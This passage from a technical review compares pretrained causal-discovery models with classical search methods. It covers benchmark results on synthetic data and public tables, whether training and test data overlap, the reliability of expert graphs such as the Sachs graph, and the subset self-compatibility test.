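| TabCausal | 2–100 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| GIES | None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Arrow | 2–100 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| CauScale | 10–500 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression in a random order | None | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

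Training on graphs the same size as the test graphs was neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. FoundCause did best with 100 variables, twice its training maximum, while TabCausal and Arrow got much worse as graphs grew, even within the range of sizes they were trained on. CauScale, which was designed for large graphs, was the only method compared that improved with size.

Some synthetic systems also depart from the usual assumptions by including a hidden common cause, a factor that the variables at the top of the graph share but that has no column in the table. GIES scored 0.49 when the top variables were independent and 0.37 when they shared a hidden cause. TabCausal fell from 0.51 to 0.43, and FoundCause only from 0.63 to 0.58. FoundCause had trained on tables with hidden causes, which may have helped.

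The benchmark also has a version of each table in which 200 of the 1,000 rows come from interventions. With these tables, TabCausal's F1 stayed at 0.50 on the synthetic systems and rose by 0.03 on the operational ones and 0.06 on the formula-based ones. In TabCausal's own paper, the gains were 0.14 on the main suite and 0.29 on the named scenarios. One likely reason for the smaller gains here is that the new benchmark intervenes on only some variables, for example two to four out of ten, so many arrows are not tested directly. Adding more interventional rows did not help in a separate test with 30 variables, where TabCausal scored 0.54 with either 200 or 800 of them.

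### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

*CausalArena* also tests directly for the effect of overlap between training and test data. For each pretrained model, it lists the kinds of graph, equation, noise and starting distribution that the model's paper or code describes as training data. It then compares the model's F1 with the average F1 of four classical search methods, separately for test data in the listed categories and for the rest. Leads are relative, so an F1 of 0.64 against a classical average of 0.40 is a lead of 60 per cent.

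| Model | Share of categories in its documented training | Lead over classical methods on the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 49% | +60% |
| TabCausal | 45% | +22% |
| CDFM | 38% | +1% |
| AVICI | 22% | −25% |
| Arrow | 18% | −17% |
| CauScale | 13% | +10% |
| SEA | 13% | −2% |

FoundCause's lead was the same on familiar and unfamiliar categories. TabCausal's lead was 4 percentage points larger on familiar categories than on unfamiliar ones, and AVICI's was 6 points larger. The researchers conclude that overlap between the training and test data does not explain the models' overall ranking.

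The test tends to understate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar categories, because most systems contain both. For equations, noise and starting distributions, the F1 of a whole system counts towards every category that appears in it. Suppose a model would score 0.7 on systems with only familiar equations and 0.5 on those with only unfamiliar ones. If every test system mixes the two equally, the model might score about 0.6 on all of them, and the measured difference would be zero. Systems with 100 variables use 6 to 10 kinds of equation each, so this effect is probably large.

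The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar graphs avoids the problem because each system has only one kind of graph. AVICI's lead was 9 points higher on familiar graphs than on unfamiliar ones. For equations, a more precise test would score each arrow according to the equation that produces its effect. The researchers report such scores but did not use them to compare familiar and unfamiliar equations.

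"Unfamiliar" also means only that a category's name has no clear match in the model's documentation. Training data generated by random neural networks, for example, may still include many curves that look like another simulator's saturation effects.

### The same models in different papers

Comparing scores across papers is another way to look for overlap, but raw scores can mislead. TabCausal fell from 0.81 on its own main suite to 0.50 on the new synthetic systems. DAGMA, which has no pretraining, fell further, from 0.72 to 0.28, so the new systems must be harder, or at least much less suited to DAGMA. TabCausal's lead over GES is more informative, because both methods ran on the same tables in each case. The first three rows come from TabCausal's own paper, and the others use a later version of the model.

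| Test data | TabCausal F1 | GES or GIES F1 | TabCausal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own main suite | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Its own named scenarios | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Its own held-out simulators | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| CausalArena, synthetic | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| CausalArena, operational | 0.42 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| CausalArena, formula-based | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Eight simulated tables in FoundCause's paper | 0.57 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

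TabCausal has a clear lead only on the suite that most resembles its training data. Graph size does not explain this, because the main suite has at most 20 variables and TabCausal scored only 0.56 on the new synthetic systems with 10 or 20. This pattern is the strongest sign of overlap with training data in any of these comparisons.

FoundCause's lead held up better. It scored 0.08 above GES on the eight simulated tables in its own paper, and between 0.05 and 0.14 above GIES in the three CausalArena families, which a different group designed. FoundCause therefore seems to have learned something that works beyond its own simulator, at least on other simulated data.

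### Thirteen public tables

The ranking changed on 13 public tables of real measurements with published causal graphs. CDFM had the highest observational F1, 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34. FoundCause scored 0.21, about the same as regression in a random order (0.20). With so few tables, the random error in each average is roughly 0.04 to 0.07, so the order of CDFM and TabCausal is uncertain.

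Six of the tables have four to nine variables each, about subjects such as cars, concrete and ozone. The other seven are larger and cover the Sachs proteins, four sets of response times from an online shop called PetShop, and two laboratory devices. Averaging the published scores separately for each group gives a different result. The last column shows results from Blöbaum and colleagues, who used six tables from much the same sources as the seven larger ones.

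| Method | Six small tables | Seven larger tables | Six tables in FoundCause's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| TabCausal | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GIES or GES | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| FoundCause | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| SEA | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

CDFM's overall lead comes from the small tables, where drawing many arrows tends to raise F1. On the ozone table, which has four variables and three accepted arrows, CDFM drew nine of the 12 possible arrows, including all three correct ones, for an F1 of 0.50. Drawing all 12, which requires no data, would have scored 0.40. Across the six small tables, drawing every possible arrow averages 0.33, a higher score than any other method in the table. On the larger tables, TabCausal was slightly ahead of CDFM in both papers.

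Both papers also rank FoundCause below TabCausal, CDFM and GES on the larger measured tables. Their agreement is more convincing than either result alone, because one of the papers is by FoundCause's own developers.

The size of FoundCause's deficit is less certain. On the seven larger tables in *CausalArena*, it averaged about 177 structural errors, compared with 30 on the six similar tables in its own paper. GES's errors only doubled, from about 41 to 81, so harder tables probably don't explain the whole increase. The way *CausalArena* ran the model may also have mattered. Blöbaum and colleagues set aside constant columns and combine ten passes, while *CausalArena* applied a threshold of 0.5 to saved probabilities, which may have skipped some of these steps. *CausalArena* used this output because it had done better on simulated systems.

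SEA shows the opposite discrepancy, with 0.24 in one paper and 0.03 in the other. SEA's input depends on the units of the columns. Blöbaum and colleagues kept the original units, as SEA's public code does, but CausalArena may have rescaled the columns first. In both cases, how the data were prepared could matter more than the differences between the models.

The seven larger tables also come from only three sources. Blöbaum and colleagues found that two of the PetShop tables contain the same measurements with the columns in a different order. They kept only one of these tables, while CausalArena counts both.

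### The accepted graph for the Sachs proteins

The Sachs data record the levels of 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in individual immune cells. Karen Sachs and colleagues published them in 2005, and they are now the best-known test of causal discovery on real data. The accepted graph is based on what biologists know about these molecules, but its arrows differ between papers. Blöbaum and colleagues use a version with 17 arrows, while Petersen used one with 20, as CausalArena apparently does. Even if the 20-arrow graph contains all 17 arrows of the other, a method that recovered the 17-arrow graph perfectly would score an F1 of only 0.92 against the 20-arrow one. That loss of 0.08 is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

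The choice of rows can matter even more. Blöbaum and colleagues tested each method on 853 cells without interventions on the measured molecules, on all 7,466 cells from every experiment, and on data simulated from the accepted graph:

| Method | 853 cells | All 7,466 cells | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| TabCausal, later version | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| PC | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
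| GES | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| SCORE | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

SCORE, an algorithm for additive-noise models, recovered almost the whole graph from simulated data but little of it from the real cells. The real cells may violate its assumptions, or the accepted graph may be wrong for them. These results are consistent with either explanation.

On the 853 cells, PC and GES each found eight of the 17 accepted links, about as many as FoundCause, and added no false ones. The data therefore support about half of the skeleton. The other links may be too weak to detect. They may also be inactive under these conditions, since biologists often establish such links in other cells and experiments. Signalling pathways can also contain feedback loops, which a causal graph without loops cannot represent.

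Another problem is that pooling all the cells makes the experimental condition a hidden common cause of the proteins it changes. FoundCause was trained on such pooled tables, which may be why its score rose on the full data while GES's fell.

### Why an expert's graph is not proof

Poinsot and colleagues note that expert knowledge is scarce and expensive, and that datasets based on common sense, such as the Tübingen pairs, depend on subjective judgments. *CausalArena* also treats the published graphs for its 13 tables as references, not verified truth.

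Many well-known benchmarks, including Asia, simulate data from an expert's graph, so the correct graph is known. A method can recover Asia's graph perfectly even if the expert was wrong about lung disease, so a high score is evidence about the method but doesn't show that the graph is medically correct. Poinsot and colleagues add that simulations leave out whatever their designers did not know how to model. They describe an experiment in which other researchers changed only the outcome equations in a benchmark for treatment effects, and the ranking of the methods shifted significantly.

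### Systems with real interventions

Causal Chambers is a pair of laboratory devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, built to test methods like these. The light tunnel has a controllable light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors. Its causal graph comes from known physics, and anyone with access can check an arrow by changing a setting and watching the sensors.

Blöbaum and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 rows from the light tunnel, with 20 variables and 39 accepted arrows. CDFM scored an F1 of 0.69, GRaSP 0.60, FoundCause and the later TabCausal 0.59 each, and GES 0.57. AVICI recovered none of the arrows. GES found 20 of the 39 links and reversed none.

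This is a favourable case for finding causal directions because a computer chose the settings at random, so settings that affect the same sensor form colliders. Few tables from hospitals or businesses contain so many independent causes.

In a separate test on the seven larger public tables, *CausalArena* includes rows from real interventions. TabCausal scored 0.46 with these rows, up from about 0.37 without them, and AVICI rose from about 0.17 to 0.28. GIES barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.29. This is the best evidence that a pretrained model can use real interventions, but it comes from only three sources.

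Gene-perturbation experiments could provide far more interventions. Biologists can silence one gene in some cells and measure the activity of many other genes. If a model predicts that gene A affects gene B, silencing A should usually change B's activity. CausalBench, a large benchmark, uses single-cell experiments of this kind. Neither *CausalArena* nor Blöbaum and colleagues test on such measurements.

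Even these experiments do not directly reveal the causal graph. In the chain X→Z→Y, silencing X changes both Z and Y, so the experiment shows that X is a cause of Y but not whether an arrow runs directly between them. If silencing one gene produces no visible change in another, the first may still be a cause of the second, because the effect may be small or another gene may compensate. It is therefore better to score predictions about the effects of interventions, which the experiments measure, than predictions about individual arrows.

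### Agreement between subsets of variables

Most real tables have neither an accepted causal graph nor an experiment to check a method's results against. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a method by running it on several subsets of the columns and checking whether the resulting graphs could all describe the same system.

Suppose the true graph is Z₂→X→Y←Z₁. Given only X, Y and Z₁, PC finds that X and Z₁ are independent causes of Y, so it correctly draws X→Y. Suppose PC then fails to detect the relation between Z₂ and Y when given only X, Y and Z₂. It wrongly treats X as a collider and draws Y→X. The two graphs contradict each other, so the analyst can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true graph.

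Splitting the rows instead of the columns might not reveal the error. Faller and colleagues give an example in which two variables are independent by coincidence, which violates faithfulness. The coincidence appears in any large sample, so PC would make the same mistake every time.

The graphs do not have to contain the same arrows to be compatible. If the full graph is X→Z→Y and Z is left out, the correct result is X→Y. If Z is instead a common cause of X and Y, the correct result marks a hidden common cause. Faller and colleagues define two kinds of compatibility:

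- **Graphical compatibility** requires a single causal graph, possibly with hidden variables, that reduces to each of the smaller graphs when the other variables are left out.
- **Interventional compatibility** requires a single causal model that fits the observed data and agrees with every effect that can be calculated from the smaller graphs.

Neither graphical nor interventional compatibility implies the other. For example, graphs with no arrows are always graphically compatible but may fail the interventional test if the variables are related.

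Faller and colleagues prove that if a method's assumptions hold for every subset, its graphs will be compatible given enough data. A contradiction therefore means an assumption is false or there are too few rows. They also define a score for how much the graphs contradict each other and report that it correlates with SHD in their experiments. The score could therefore help an analyst choose between methods when the true graph is unknown.

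The test would be quick for most pretrained models. *CausalArena* reports that TabCausal takes about 0.2 seconds per graph once loaded, so 200 subsets would take less than a minute. But most of these models assume that there are no hidden causes. Leaving out a common cause violates that assumption, so a contradiction might only reflect the choice of columns. FoundCause is a better candidate because its training labels for tables with hidden variables follow the same rules for leaving variables out.

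A contradiction does not show which graph is wrong, so the graph for the full table may be correct even if some of the smaller ones are not. Faller and colleagues argue that a contradiction is still a reason not to trust the method on that table.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a method can be consistent and wrong. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts the variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each one is. It draws an arrow from each variable to every later one and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs are always compatible, whatever the true causes are. Sorting by variance has a similar weakness, since removing one column does not change the variance of the others. A pretrained model that had learned this shortcut would order the variables consistently across subsets. Changing a column's units would be more likely to expose the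 shortcut.
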